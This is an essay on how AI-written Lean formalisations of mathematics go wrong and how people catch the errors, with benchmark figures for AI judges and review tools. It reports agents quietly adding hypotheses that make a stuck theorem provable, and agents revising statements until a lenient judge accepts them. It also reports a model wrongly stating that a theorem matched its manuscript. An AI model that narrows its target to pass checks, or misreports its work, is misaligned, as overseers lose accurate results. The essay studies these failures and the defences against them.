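The timing of a hint also matters, because people choosing between two readings of a problem may already know which one the agent can prove. If they choose the reading to fit the available proof, they make the agent look better than it is. In Problem 741(i), the reading decided whether the agent had an answer at all. Nothing suggests that anyone chose it to fit the proof, but the choice is more convincing when it rests on the original paper or, as with Green, on the person who posed the problem.

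Proof hints may become less necessary as agents improve. On Problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates, Liu and colleagues' agent kept getting stuck on a key lemma. They separated the lemma from the rest of the proof and had GPT-5.2 write a hint in ordinary prose, with a budget of about $1,000 for the problem. Moalla and colleagues later solved the same formal problem with GPT-5.2 in h1 for $81.52, without this procedure. But Nexus could not have learned from better tools or more persistence that Green meant complex-valued functions.

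### When the agent changes the statement

An agent that can edit a statement may also repair it without asking. Liu and colleagues present this as a strength. During the Brascamp–Lieb project, their agent was working on a lemma about the degenerate case of a space with dimension 0. It found that the inequality could fail there unless a parameter β was 0, so it added a hypothesis:

```
(hβ_empty : β = 0)     -- the agent's addition
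```

The change looks harmless because the main theorem excludes dimension 0. Even if another proof used the lemma, Lean would first require a proof that β = 0.

The same freedom is dangerous when the agent applies it to the target theorem. An agent stuck because of the faulty "for all" rule could make the theorem provable by restricting it to derivations that never use the rule. Lean would accept the proof and the `sorry` would disappear, but the theorem would no longer cover everything the book's version covers. Feng and colleagues list this among 13 types of fault they found in work they had accepted and later reversed. They call it *silent strengthening* because the hypotheses get stronger, which makes the theorem weaker.

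An agent can prove the wrong statement without intending to deceive. When a counterexample shows that the statement is false, the agent may add a hypothesis that excludes the counterexample and then complete the proof. This is a good repair if the hypothesis was part of the intended claim, and a false success if it was not. For example, adding the eigenvariable condition to Gallier's rule and excluding the rule altogether both remove the same counterexample, but the first restores the rule and the second changes his theorem.

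Part of the remedy is to stop rewarding agents only for finished proofs. In the textbook project, a faithful statement that still ended in `sorry` counted as progress, while a proved but unfaithful one had to be undone. After the system repaired a statement in response to a counterexample, it checked that the repair had not narrowed the claim. *AIProver* (2026), which describes another agent for formalising research mathematics, includes the instruction to "never trade the statement for the proof". The agent must also write the theorem with `sorry` within its first few actions, before looking for lemmas, so that it has a version to go back to.

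Instructing a model not to change the theorem statement can fail, so it is safer to enforce the rule in software. AlphaProof Nexus does this with edit markers and a final comparison. h1's prompt forbids changes to any given definition or theorem, but h1 doesn't rely on the model obeying. Its validator compiles the original problem separately, keeps the result where the agent can't reach it, and compares the submitted theorem with it. If the agent has weakened the theorem, the validator rejects the submission, even if the proof is valid Lean.

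The lock must cover everything that determines what the target statement means, including any answer the agent is allowed to fill in. Open Quantum Problem 13 is about how many *mutually unbiased bases* (a kind of matched set of measurements) can exist. Its formal version originally let the agent choose the proposed maximum, so the statement did not specify a particular conjecture. Moalla and colleagues replaced it with the conjecture that the maximum in dimension six is three.

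A lock also preserves any mistake that was there from the start, so an agent with a faulty target needs a legitimate way to object. h1 can submit a disproof, which must prove the negation of the entire original theorem. In its prompt, h1 is instructed not to try this merely because the proof is hard, and never to give up. This persistence helps on open problems. On six Erdős problems, one attempt with the detailed prompts did better than six with one-line prompts. However, persistence could also keep an agent working on a target that it has good reason to doubt but can't disprove.

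LeanMarathon's workers can object more easily, because they can file an issue about a lemma without disproving it. An issue about a target theorem could go to a person, who would decide whether to change the statement, which would stay locked for the agent.

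## Checking statements by machine

Most of the repairs described so far began when someone read the Lean code and noticed a fault. AI systems now write statements much faster than experts can read them, so developers have built programs to look for the same faults. No program can prove that a statement matches what its author meant, but several can catch statements that don't.

### How often AI-written statements are wrong

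In *From 67% to 97%*, Igor Rivin (2026) tested Harmonic's prover Aristotle on 823 problems from *Problems and Theorems in Analysis*, a collection by George Pólya and Gábor Szegő. Aristotle wrote both the formal statement and the proof. It produced a complete machine-checked proof for 97.6% of the problems, but only 67.3% of its formalisations were faithful to the original problem. At least 249 of its roughly 803 proofs therefore did not establish what the problem asked for.

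One problem concerns a balance and weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. If the weights can go in either pan, they can balance an object of any whole-number weight in exactly one way. An object of weight 5, for example, needs the 3 and the 1 beside it and the 9 opposite. Aristotle proved that there is always a way, but left out the claim that there is only one.

In Rivin's other two examples, Aristotle proved helpful lemmas but never stated the main theorem. Anyone who opened the file would notice the omission, so the errors Rivin counts range from obvious to subtle. Rivin also offers a competing tool, which he reports scored 97.4% on the same problems. His post doesn't explain how he decided which statements were faithful.

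*Aria* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that formalised 100 algebra problems from PhD qualifying exams and the research literature. Lean accepted 69 of the statements. A doctoral student in algebra who contributes to Mathlib labelled all 69, and a second expert checked the labels. They found 17 of the 69 (25%) unfaithful.

Error rates can be much higher in research mathematics. On ShadowBench, a set of 178 research-level problems, the best agent's statements compiled for 61.8% of the problems but were faithful for only 11.2%, according to *AIProver*. More than four in five of the statements that compiled therefore misstated the problem.

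### Test lemmas

A test lemma is a simple fact that must be provable if a definition is right. Two of them would have caught both faulty versions of the definition of "all coefficients are odd" discussed earlier:

```
theorem test_1 : HasOddCoeffs (1 + X)          -- must be provable
theorem test_2 : ¬ HasOddCoeffs (1 + X ^ 2)    -- must be provable
```

The original definition fails the first test because no polynomial satisfies it. The repair that checked only the non-zero coefficients passes the first test but fails the second. A good set of tests therefore includes objects that should *not* satisfy the definition. The faulty "for all" rule in the logic textbook also needed a test of this kind, such as checking whether the rule can derive "every number is even" from "y is even".

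*Formal Conjectures* recommends testing every new definition and contains 2,144 tests, nearly all with proofs. Lean can settle many of them by calculation. Tests for integer sequences can be taken from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which lists the first terms of each one. For example, a Lean definition of the prime numbers is wrong if its first terms are 1, 2, 3, 5, because the sequence starts with 2.

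Passing such tests does little to show that the theorem using the definition is stated correctly. Buzzard's flawed version of Fermat's Last Theorem would pass any test of its definitions, because they are all correct. To test a whole statement, one can add special cases whose answers mathematicians already know. One example involves Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every size 4k, and they know this for every k up to 166. If a prover disproved one of the known cases, something in the Lean code would have to be wrong.

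### Routine attempts to prove and disprove

A prover can also test a statement by trying to prove it or its negation. The Formal Conjectures project runs AlphaProof this way on statements already in the repository and on new submissions before reviewers accept them. Its maintainers report that the results mainly reveal misformalisations.

This check needs no reference version and no test written in advance. But it only works if the error makes the statement easy to prove or disprove, and half of the unfaithful statements in the audit of 100 were at least as hard as the originals. Neither a failed attempt on such a statement nor an ordinary-looking proof of it reveals the error.

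### Comparing two formal statements

If two people or AI systems formalise the same prose separately, a prover can try to derive each version from the other. One version can also be a reference that experts have already checked. A failed derivation may point to the error. Buzzard's flawed statement implies the repaired one, because it covers more cases, but the reverse derivation fails when a is 0.

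This comparison has the same weakness as Mohammad and Sheikh's definition of faithfulness, because any two theorems count as equivalent once both have proofs. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational". A better prover will find more such unrelated pairs equivalent.

Mohammad and Sheikh limit the prover's time, while SemantEq limits the steps that may lead from one statement to the other. A proof may rearrange the logic, rewrite an expression using an equation or equivalence from Mathlib, change variables, or weaken the statement in a few simple ways, such as dropping half of an "and". For example, x + y = z can become y + x = z, because Mathlib contains the rule that the order of addition doesn't matter. Proving the second statement from scratch isn't allowed. A program looks for forbidden steps in the full proof that Lean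 checks, and there must be an acceptable proof in each direction.

Li and colleagues tested this on part of ProofNetVerif, a benchmark from *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024). The full benchmark contains 3,752 AI-written formalisations, of which human labellers judged only 1,142 faithful. An automatic search for permitted proofs accepted none of 934 non-equivalent pairs but missed 127 of 369 equivalent ones. An older method, BEq+, accepted 10 non-equivalent pairs and missed 141 equivalent ones. The labels are open to dispute, since these counts use labels that Li and colleagues revised, and the published labels class 471 of the same pairs as equivalent rather than 369.

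A language model also wrote proofs. With two of four prompts, it proved both directions for about two in five of the non-equivalent pairs. All these proofs were valid Lean, but the program that checks for forbidden steps rejected all 104 non-equivalent pairs. With the best prompt, the program accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs, while the search without a model found acceptable proofs for only 266. With this restriction, a better prover can show that more rewordings are equivalent without making unrelated theorems count as equivalent too.

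The danger is smaller for an open problem, because the prover usually can't prove or disprove either version on its own, so a proof that they are equivalent must use some real connection between them. But a new conjecture has no trusted reference, and two fresh formalisations may contain the same mistake. Even when there is a reference, a candidate that repeats a mistake in it will pass.

ShadowBench breaks the reference into smaller statements, called *shadows*, that together express the whole claim. The candidate must imply every shadow, and the shadows together must imply the candidate. For the weighing problem, one shadow could be that every number has a representation and another that no number has more than one. Aristotle's version would imply only the first, so the check would also show that uniqueness was missing.

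### AI judges

An AI judge reads the prose and the Lean and decides whether they match. It needs no reference, which makes it the most widely applicable of these checks, but its verdict comes with no proof. It can let an unfaithful statement through (a *false acceptance*) or reject a faithful one (a *false alarm*).

Wang, Xie and colleagues compared several judges, all using Gemini 2.5 Pro, on their 69 algebra statements. The simplest judge prompted the model directly. Another translated the Lean back into prose and compared the result with the original. The team's own judge, AriaScorer, split the claim into assumptions and conclusions, looked up the Mathlib definition of every Lean term, and compared the statements piece by piece.

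In *FormalRx*, Wang and colleagues tested other models on ConsistencyCheck, a set of statements from two widely used benchmarks in which experts had marked the errors. About a third of the statements are unfaithful.

| Judge | Labelled set | False acceptances | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked directly | Algebra | 53% (9 of 17) | 13% (7 of 52) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, translating back | Algebra | 6% (1 of 17) | 87% (45 of 52) |
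| AriaScorer, lenient | Algebra | 29% (5 of 17) | 4% (2 of 52) |
| AriaScorer, strict | Algebra | 12% (2 of 17) | 19% (10 of 52) |
| GPT-5.2 | ConsistencyCheck | 13% | about 37% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | ConsistencyCheck | 27% | about 13% |
| GPT-5-mini | ConsistencyCheck | 32% | about 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ConsistencyCheck | 51% | about 2% |

(The false-alarm rates for ConsistencyCheck follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall.)

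Accuracy alone does not show these differences. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both right about 83% or 84% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted half of the bad statements. GPT-5.2 may be the most useful of the four for deciding which statements an expert should read, even though it has the lowest accuracy. Its many false alarms take up the expert's time, but a statement that is wrongly accepted may never be checked again.

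The algebra results suggest that a judge needs to see the definitions. In both settings, AriaScorer accepted fewer unfaithful statements than the same model asked directly, and in the lenient setting it also rejected fewer faithful ones. The test included only 17 unfaithful statements, so the percentages are rough.

Planted errors seem easier to find than natural ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed about 15% of the unfaithful statements in the *FormalRx* test set, where an AI model had inserted the errors, against 51% in ConsistencyCheck. The sets differ in other ways too, which may explain some of the gap. Still, I would not expect a judge's score on planted errors to hold for natural ones.

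How much a judge helps also depends on how many statements are bad to begin with. If a share u of the statements is unfaithful, and the judge has a false-acceptance rate m and a false-alarm rate f, the unfaithful share among the statements it accepts is

u·m / (u·m + (1 − u)(1 − f)).

With the GPT-5.2 figures and Rivin's error rate of about 33%, this comes to 9%. With the error rate on ShadowBench, about 82% of the statements that compile, it comes to 48%. The same judge would leave one set fairly clean and the other about half wrong. (The calculation assumes that the judge performs equally well on both, and it would probably do worse on research mathematics.)

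The models in the table are no longer the best available, but newer ones also miss conditions. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026. The claim in one manuscript is that a two-dimensional complex (a shape built from triangles) with certain properties exists. The main theorem in Lean is a single line that refers to a definition elsewhere, and neither that definition nor anything it relies on requires the shape to be two-dimensional.

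OpenAI's notes state that the Lean formalisation leaves this condition out. Yet when Shen and colleagues gave OpenAI's Astra model access to the whole project, it focused on details of the proof and wrongly reported that the theorem matched the manuscript. Shen and colleagues have built a tool that picks out the definitions a reviewer needs, along with 501 review tasks. They have not yet measured the tool's accuracy against human verdicts, and the tasks' reference labels are provisional judgements by AI models.

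### When several models share a misreading

Using several judges can catch more bad statements than using one, but only if the judges miss different statements. GPT-5-mini missed 32% of the bad statements in ConsistencyCheck and GPT-5.3-Codex missed 27%. Both would miss only about 9% if their mistakes were independent, but the figure could be as high as 27% if they tend to miss the same statements, which is no better than using GPT-5.3-Codex alone.

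Models learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to fill a gap in a problem's wording in the same way. AlphaProof Nexus first took "density" in Erdős Problem 125 to mean natural density, and several other models might well have done the same. Their formalisations would then agree, and a similar model acting as judge would probably accept them. That agreement would be evidence that this is a natural reading of the sentence, but not that Erdős meant it.

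AI judges also read Lean terms as the textbook notions they resemble, which *Aria* lists among their common failures. In Problem 274, `Partition` looks like the ordinary idea of dividing a group into parts, but for subgroups it means something else. A model that relies on the name when writing the statement may approve it for the same reason. Translating the Lean back into prose can hide the error, since the model may turn `Partition` back into "partition".

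Repeated attempts make this worse. Li and colleagues point out that a model trained against a judge that accepts unfaithful statements learns to produce them. Something similar can happen without training when an agent keeps revising a statement until a judge accepts it, because this removes only the errors the judge detects.

Combining checks that fail for different reasons probably helps more than adding another judge of the same kind. A test lemma for Problem 274 could have stated that the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 3 count as a covering of the whole numbers. A prover would have proved this from the formal definition, regardless of what the judges thought "covering" meant.

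### Separate agents for statement and proof

Some systems also give the statement and the proof to different agents. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a statement agent searches Lean's libraries for suitable definitions, writes the theorem, and compares it with the prose. The agent revises the theorem until the code compiles and its own review finds no fault. The main theorem then stays unchanged while other agents try to prove it.

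If the proof agents split the theorem into smaller claims, they must first prove in Lean that those claims together imply it. They can also send a doubtful claim to the statement agent for review. The theorem itself is locked, as in AlphaProof Nexus and h1, so a stuck agent can't change it, but any mistake already in it remains.

Chen and colleagues tried the statement agent on 143 theorems from theoretical computer science, with GPT-6.1 Sol as an outside judge:

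| Underlying model | Compiled | Judged faithful | Claude Code with the same model, judged faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 97% | 57% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99% | 62% | 29% |

The procedure clearly helped, but the outside judge still rejected about two in five of the statements that compiled, even though the agent was supposed to review each statement before returning it. This may be partly because the same model writes and reviews each statement. The published success rates are based on the AI judge's verdicts, so some of the rejections may also be false alarms.

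Somebody also has to choose which theorem to formalise. Chen and colleagues present one of their three research results under a heading about fields of positive characteristic, number systems in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. They state openly that the theorem their agents verified is about characteristic zero, which covers the rational and real numbers, and that its proof relies on a theorem OpenAI had already formalised. A reader who saw only the heading and the successful check would credit the system with a different result from the one it verified.

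A formal statement that predates the proof gives better protection, because nobody could have written it to suit the proof. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced an AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomial maps. Formal Conjectures already contained the conjecture in Lean, and a formal proof confirmed the counterexample against that version.

### Combining the checks with human review

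The Formal Conjectures project uses most of these methods together. When someone submits a new statement, reviewers use language models to compare the Lean code with its source, and AlphaProof searches for a quick proof or disproof. A person who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics must then approve the statement. Before the first release, Mathlib maintainers and other outside experts audited the initial set of problems.

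The checks continue after a statement enters the repository. Gemini and other tools compare it with its source and flag possible discrepancies for a person to examine. Outside provers also attempt it, and mathematicians report mistakes. If an AI system produces a claimed resolution of an open problem, someone inspects the statement again. Corrections also go back to the sources, and Bloom regularly clarifies the wording of problems on his website as a result.

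Even so, the audit found that at least 14% of the statements it sampled were unfaithful. The sample came from a frozen early version, so the rate for new statements may be lower. According to the project, the risk remains until a statement has a full proof. I think that is slightly optimistic, because Loreaux's joke also has a full proof. A proof helps mainly by giving someone a reason to reread the statement.

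The OEIS conjectures took less effort to formalise in Lean. Gemini selected 500 from a pool of 2,649, and a Gemini-based agent formalised them. Eight were removed for technical reasons. AlphaProof Nexus attempted the other 492 and settled 44. A person reviewed all 44 results and found no misformalisation.

The subject helps to explain this good result. Most of the conjectures involve only whole numbers and elementary operations, so their meaning doesn't depend on long chains of definitions. But finding no errors in 44 statements is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7% among statements Nexus can settle, and the review didn't cover the other 448.

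Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, later gave the same 492 statements to general-purpose models with simple tools and a budget of $50 per attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them. Adamczewski did not check the statements further and thinks at least some are probably misformalised. He also expects misformalised statements to be easier to settle than correct ones. If so, the review that found no errors in 44 results is more reassuring than it looks, because misformalised statements should have been over-represented among them. Errors that leave a problem just as hard would still go unnoticed.

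When Adamczewski ran a second proof checker, it rejected solutions that the first had accepted for five of the conjectures, because the Lean formalisations of those conjectures had an unusual defect. The defect may have been technical rather than mathematical, but it had gone unnoticed until then.

Adamczewski and Bloom took more care over the 18 new formal statements they needed for their benchmark of Erdős problems. An AI system wrote the statements, and Bloom then read every one.

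## How much a human reviewer has to read

Reading 18 formal statements is manageable if each is a few lines long and uses Mathlib's definitions. Other theorems depend on thousands of lines of new definitions, and their proofs can add millions more lines. A reviewer needs to know which of these lines affect what the theorem means.

### Why proofs can be skipped and definitions can't

*How to read Lean* advises ignoring everything after `:=` in a theorem and reading only the statement and perhaps the definitions and notation it uses. This works because the kernel has checked the proof, and a different proof wouldn't change the theorem's meaning. In a definition, however, the text after `:=` gives a new term its meaning, and the kernel can't check whether that meaning is the intended one.

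A small invented project shows the difference. A number is *perfect* if it equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. The project proves that no power of 2 is perfect, with dots here in place of the proofs:

```
def divisorSum (n : ℕ) : ℕ := ∑ d ∈ n.properDivisors, d
def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop := 0 < n ∧ divisorSum n = n
def powersBelow (k : ℕ) : Finset ℕ := (Finset.range k).image (2 ^ ·)

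theorem sum_powersBelow (k : ℕ) : (∑ d ∈ powersBelow k, d) = 2 ^ k - 1 := …
theorem divisorSum_two_pow (k : ℕ) : divisorSum (2 ^ k) = 2 ^ k - 1 := …
theorem no_perfect_power (k : ℕ) : ¬ IsPerfect (2 ^ k) := …
```

The divisors of 2ᵏ below 2ᵏ itself are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2ᵏ⁻¹, and they add up to 2ᵏ − 1, one short of 2ᵏ. `powersBelow` is the set of these divisors, and only the proofs and the lemma `sum_powersBelow` use it.

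If `powersBelow` left out one of the powers, `sum_powersBelow` would be false and the agent would lose time trying to prove it. The final theorem would be safe, because its statement doesn't depend on `powersBelow`. A mistake in `divisorSum` would be more serious, because it would change the meaning of `IsPerfect`, and therefore of the final theorem, without changing the theorem's text.

### How Lean Compass picks out what to read

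Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, describe a tool that draws a Lean project as a graph, with a link from each theorem or definition to everything it uses. Their algorithm Lean Compass starts at a target theorem and follows these links to find what a reviewer has to read. It follows every link except those that occur only in the proof of a theorem. In the example it works like this:

| Link | Where it occurs | What Lean Compass does |
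|---|---|---|
| `no_perfect_power` → `IsPerfect` | Statement | Follows it |
| `no_perfect_power` → `divisorSum_two_pow` | Proof | Drops it |
| `IsPerfect` → `divisorSum` | Body of a definition | Follows it |
| `divisorSum_two_pow` → `divisorSum` | Statement | Never gets there |
| `divisorSum_two_pow` → `sum_powersBelow`, `powersBelow` | Proof | Never gets there |
| `sum_powersBelow` → `powersBelow` | Statement | Never gets there |

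`divisorSum` uses only Mathlib, which the tool treats as trusted, so the search ends there. The reviewer has to read three of the six items, namely the target theorem, `IsPerfect` and `divisorSum`. Lean Compass also lists every axiom that the project adds, even if no statement mentions it, because a false axiom can be used to prove anything.

Yanahama and Sannai argue that if everything on the list is correct, and Mathlib is too, then the target theorem expresses what it should. As worded, this is almost trivial, because the target is itself on the list. The useful part is their reason, that nothing off the list can change the target's meaning. Items off the list may still be wrong, so anyone who wants to use `sum_powersBelow` for something else has to run the search again from there.

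The list has two gaps. Lean Compass would not list a Mathlib definition that is correct but differs from what its name suggests, as `Partition` did in Erdős Problem 274. It can also miss custom notation, because Lean replaces notation with its meaning before storing a theorem, which leaves no link to follow. If Loreaux had redefined powers through an ordinary definition, it would appear on the list, but not if he had used notation alone. A reviewer can check for custom notation by having Lean display the stored statement with notation switched off.

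### How far the reading shrank

Yanahama and Sannai ran Lean Compass on theorems from six projects:

| Project | Theorems | Items reached through all links | Items left to read | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | 8 | 213–315 | 1–2 | 99% |
| Carleson's theorem | 9 | 885–1,963 | 5–105 | 96% |
| Brownian motion | 5 | 46–227 | 2–14 | 94% |
| PhysLib (theoretical physics) | 5 | 29–337 | 11–94 | 69% |
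| Buzzard's Fermat project | 6 | 4–31 | 1–16 | 60% |
| XMSS (digital signatures) | 5 | 9–45 | 8–22 | 27% |

For six of the eight theorems about prime numbers, the only item left was the theorem itself, because its statement uses nothing beyond Mathlib.

The percentages mostly reflect how much of each project consists of proofs, and are a poor guide to how much reading remains. The signature project had the smallest reduction, but none of its theorems left more than 22 items to read, while two intermediate theorems in the Carleson project each left 105 after a reduction of about 90%. Yanahama and Sannai counted items but have not measured how long a review takes, and one item can be a single line or a page.

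Two theorems with much the same proof can need very different amounts of reading. Carleson's theorem is about *Fourier series*, which express a periodic function as a sum of waves. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) derives it from a much more general theorem, in a project of about 35,600 lines. A reviewer has to read 25 items for the general theorem, because it concerns kinds of spaces and operators that the team had to define. Carleson's theorem requires reading only five, although its proof rests on nearly everything else in the project.

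A reviewer who reads those five items also learns that the Lean version requires the function to be continuous, whereas Carleson's 1966 theorem covers every square-integrable function, including many discontinuous ones. Becker and colleagues mention this restriction, but someone who had only heard that Carleson's theorem has a Lean proof might assume that the proof covers every square-integrable function.

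### From one line to thousands

Fermat's Last Theorem is near the easy end of the range. Its statement involves only positive integers, addition, powers and equality, so a reader can inspect it quickly even though Claude's proof has 13 million lines. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, contrasts it with a theorem that looks almost as short in Lean:

```
theorem moonshineConjecture :
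  ∃ e : VOA.Aut Vnat ≃* MonsterGroup,            -- Vnat's symmetries form the Monster
  char Vnat = fun τ => VOA.jInvariant τ - 744    -- and its character is j − 744
```

The Monster is a group (a system of symmetries) with about 8 × 10⁵³ elements, and j is a function from number theory. The theorem connects them through an algebraic structure, `Vnat`. To check that the Lean code expresses this, a reader has to find out how two large repositories define `Vnat`, its symmetries, its character, `jInvariant` and `MonsterGroup`. Guu asks, for example, whether the symmetries have to preserve a particular element of `Vnat`, as the textbook definition requires, which a reader can't tell from the name `Aut`.

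Some conjectures are hard to state in Lean. Buzzard asked on the Lean community's chat how far Lean was from stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and Sébastien Gouëzel answered "Quite far" (Buzzard 2019, *The Hodge Conjecture*). Formal Conjectures has since received a proposed statement that relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, according to Buzzard's November 2026 post on Xena, because Mathlib still lacks some of the definitions it needs.

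The classification of finite simple groups lists all the building blocks of finite groups. It has eighteen infinite families and 26 *sporadic* groups that fit no family. One family contains the cyclic groups of prime size, another contains the alternating groups on five or more symbols, and the other sixteen are groups of Lie type. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by engineers and mathematicians, produced a Lean proof of the classification in 24 days. The proof is about 43.1 million lines long.

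The file with the formal statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. By Buzzard's count, about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter. A reviewer can therefore skip about 98% of the imported code and all of the proof. The remaining lines would fill roughly 140 pages at 40 lines a page, which is a lot of work to check but possible. Yet Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of the sporadic groups.

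The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge made with Claude and released on 20 November 2026 shows a similar contrast between what a proof needs and what people read. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), three groups counted everything reachable from the proof's five main theorems, and each found about 1.48 million declarations. The dependency maps that others drew for human readers show tens to hundreds of declarations.

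### When a proof is evidence for its definitions

Buzzard argues that, without human checking, the fact that Axiom's code proves the classification is by far the strongest evidence that it is stated correctly. A proof is valid only relative to the definitions, but it can still be evidence that they are correct if most mistakes in them would have made the theorem false.

Suppose Tau Ceti's definition of the Monster accidentally described some other group. The real Monster is a finite simple group, so it would then be missing from the list, and the formal statement that every finite simple group is on the list would be false. The proof rules this out, and it does the same for every other simple group that mathematicians know. (A missing entry goes unnoticed if another entry covers it. If the Lean version started the alternating groups at six symbols instead of five, the theorem would survive,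 because the alternating group on five symbols is also a group of Lie type.)

The proof doesn't rule out a list that is too long. If the Lean version started the alternating groups at four symbols, the theorem would still be true, although the group on four symbols isn't simple. That mistake would do little damage, but if a whole family were defined so loosely that every finite group belonged to it, the theorem would be trivial. A separate theorem that every group on the list is simple would catch both mistakes.

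The same reasoning applies to other theorems. If a definition appears in only one place in a statement, the effect of an error depends on where that is:

| Position of the definition | Too narrow | Too wide |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Theorem gets weaker, so the error can survive | Theorem gets stronger, so the proof may fail |
| Conclusion | Theorem gets stronger, so the proof may fail | Theorem gets weaker, so the error can survive |

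Guu gives an example of a hypothesis that is too narrow. Suppose a library wrongly defines `IsPrime` as "prime and greater than 3". With that definition, its users can correctly prove that every number satisfying `IsPrime` leaves remainder 1 or 5 when divided by 6, although this is false for the ordinary primes 2 and 3.

A wrong definition can also go unnoticed because the theorem barely depends on the part that is wrong. If `divisorSum` left out the divisor 1, its sums would only get smaller, so the sum for a power of 2 would still be less than the number itself, and `no_perfect_power` could still be proved. But 6 would no longer be perfect, because its sum would be 2 + 3 = 5, so a test lemma stating that 6 is perfect would expose the error.

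Several different theorems that use the same definition give better evidence that it is correct than one does. If Axiom had swapped the names of the Monster and another sporadic group, the list would still contain the same groups, so the classification would still hold. Guu's theorem takes `MonsterGroup` from Axiom's repository, so the swap would make it false, provided its other definitions are right.

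Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, offers another possible check on Tau Ceti's definitions. He separately constructs eight of the infinite families and 15 of the 26 sporadic groups, and proves their sizes and simplicity. To use this as evidence, somebody would have to prove that the corresponding groups in the two libraries are the same up to relabelling. Comparing sizes isn't always enough, because two of the infinite families contain different groups of equal size. Höhn's collection also doesn't include the Monster.

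A formal proof is stronger evidence that its definitions are right when people already knew the argument. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, follows the original published proof, so its definitions had to work in a very long series of known arguments. Axiom counts 34 noteworthy places where the agents ran into trouble and the formal proof had to depart from the literature. A badly wrong definition would probably have caused many more.

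For an open problem, a quick proof can be evidence against the definitions, since a mistake may have made the problem easy. A statement formalised without a proof, such as the one proposed for the Hodge conjecture, needs examples to support its definitions. The Lean community took this approach with the Liquid Tensor Experiment, an earlier project to formalise a theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze. The community explained the statement piece by piece and supported the definitions with a folder of examples.

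### Learning to read a statement

Mathematicians can learn to read Lean much faster than they can learn to write proofs in it, according to Liehr and colleagues' guide for people who want to formalise their own papers with AI. A reader first needs to check the type of every object. The function f(x) = x², for instance, may take real numbers or only natural numbers, and Lean code has to specify which.

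She then compares the hypotheses with those in the paper, looking for missing or extra ones. Without the hypothesis that b is nonnegative, for example, the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 would be false for a = 1 and b = −3, because Lean treats the square root of a negative number as 0, so the left side would be 0 and the right side −1. With an extra hypothesis that a = b, the statement would be true but nearly worthless, because both sides would equal a.

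The guide also compares an AI-generated statement with one that a person has curated. The perfect-number project shows how much such editing can help. An editor who knows Mathlib would notice that it already defines perfect numbers, and would replace the project's own definitions:

```
theorem no_perfect_power (k : ℕ) : ¬ IsPerfect (2 ^ k)       -- three items to read
theorem no_perfect_power (k : ℕ) : ¬ Nat.Perfect (2 ^ k)     -- one item to read
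```

An agent can then prove in Lean that the two definitions agree, which carries the old proof over to the new statement.

To practise, Liehr and colleagues had a language model produce two Lean versions of the same theorem, one directly from Mathlib and one with a subtle error, and had to work out which was which. Their co-author Mitchell Taylor started with little programming experience and missed several lectures in his Lean course. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) estimates that about ten hours of class time was enough for him to check confidently that his papers were formalised correctly.

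Taylor's confidence is encouraging, but nobody has measured how many errors a reader like him would miss. He was also checking his own theorems, so he knew what each one was supposed to mean. Ten hours of Lean would not prepare him to judge the definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, because that requires a group theorist.

Reviewers may also have to read the same definitions more than once. To combine the two repositories behind the moonshine theorem, Guu had to move one of them to newer versions of Lean and Mathlib. The kernel can confirm that the proofs still work after such a move, but a person has to check that the definitions still mean the same thing. Guu's theorem now uses a fixed copy of that repository, which avoids unexpected changes but misses later corrections.

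A reviewer could save time by running Lean Compass on the old and new versions and rereading only the listed items that differ. Changes to Mathlib's own definitions wouldn't appear on either list, so she would have to look for those separately.

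## How far a machine-checked AI proof can be trusted without review

Many AI-written proofs become public before anyone has compared their formal statements with the claims they accompany. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by its models, about 45% of them with some Lean code. It later withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman reports in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that the models spent an average of three hours on each result. It troubles him that people considered the problems solved on the day of the release, before mathematicians could check the results.

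Some people think that the papers with Lean code must be correct. Others think the code is worth little, because Lean's kernel has had a bug and AI systems cheat. In his November post on Xena, Buzzard argues that the truth is in between and proposes four questions to ask about a Lean repository, particularly an AI-generated one. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies them to its own Lean files, in this order:

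1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

When Buzzard wrote his post, nobody had yet done all four tests for many of OpenAI's papers. He had no reason to think that the tests would fail.

### Lean code that leaves out the main theorem

By Buzzard's count, about 290 of OpenAI's theorems came with Lean code. For around 38 of these (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

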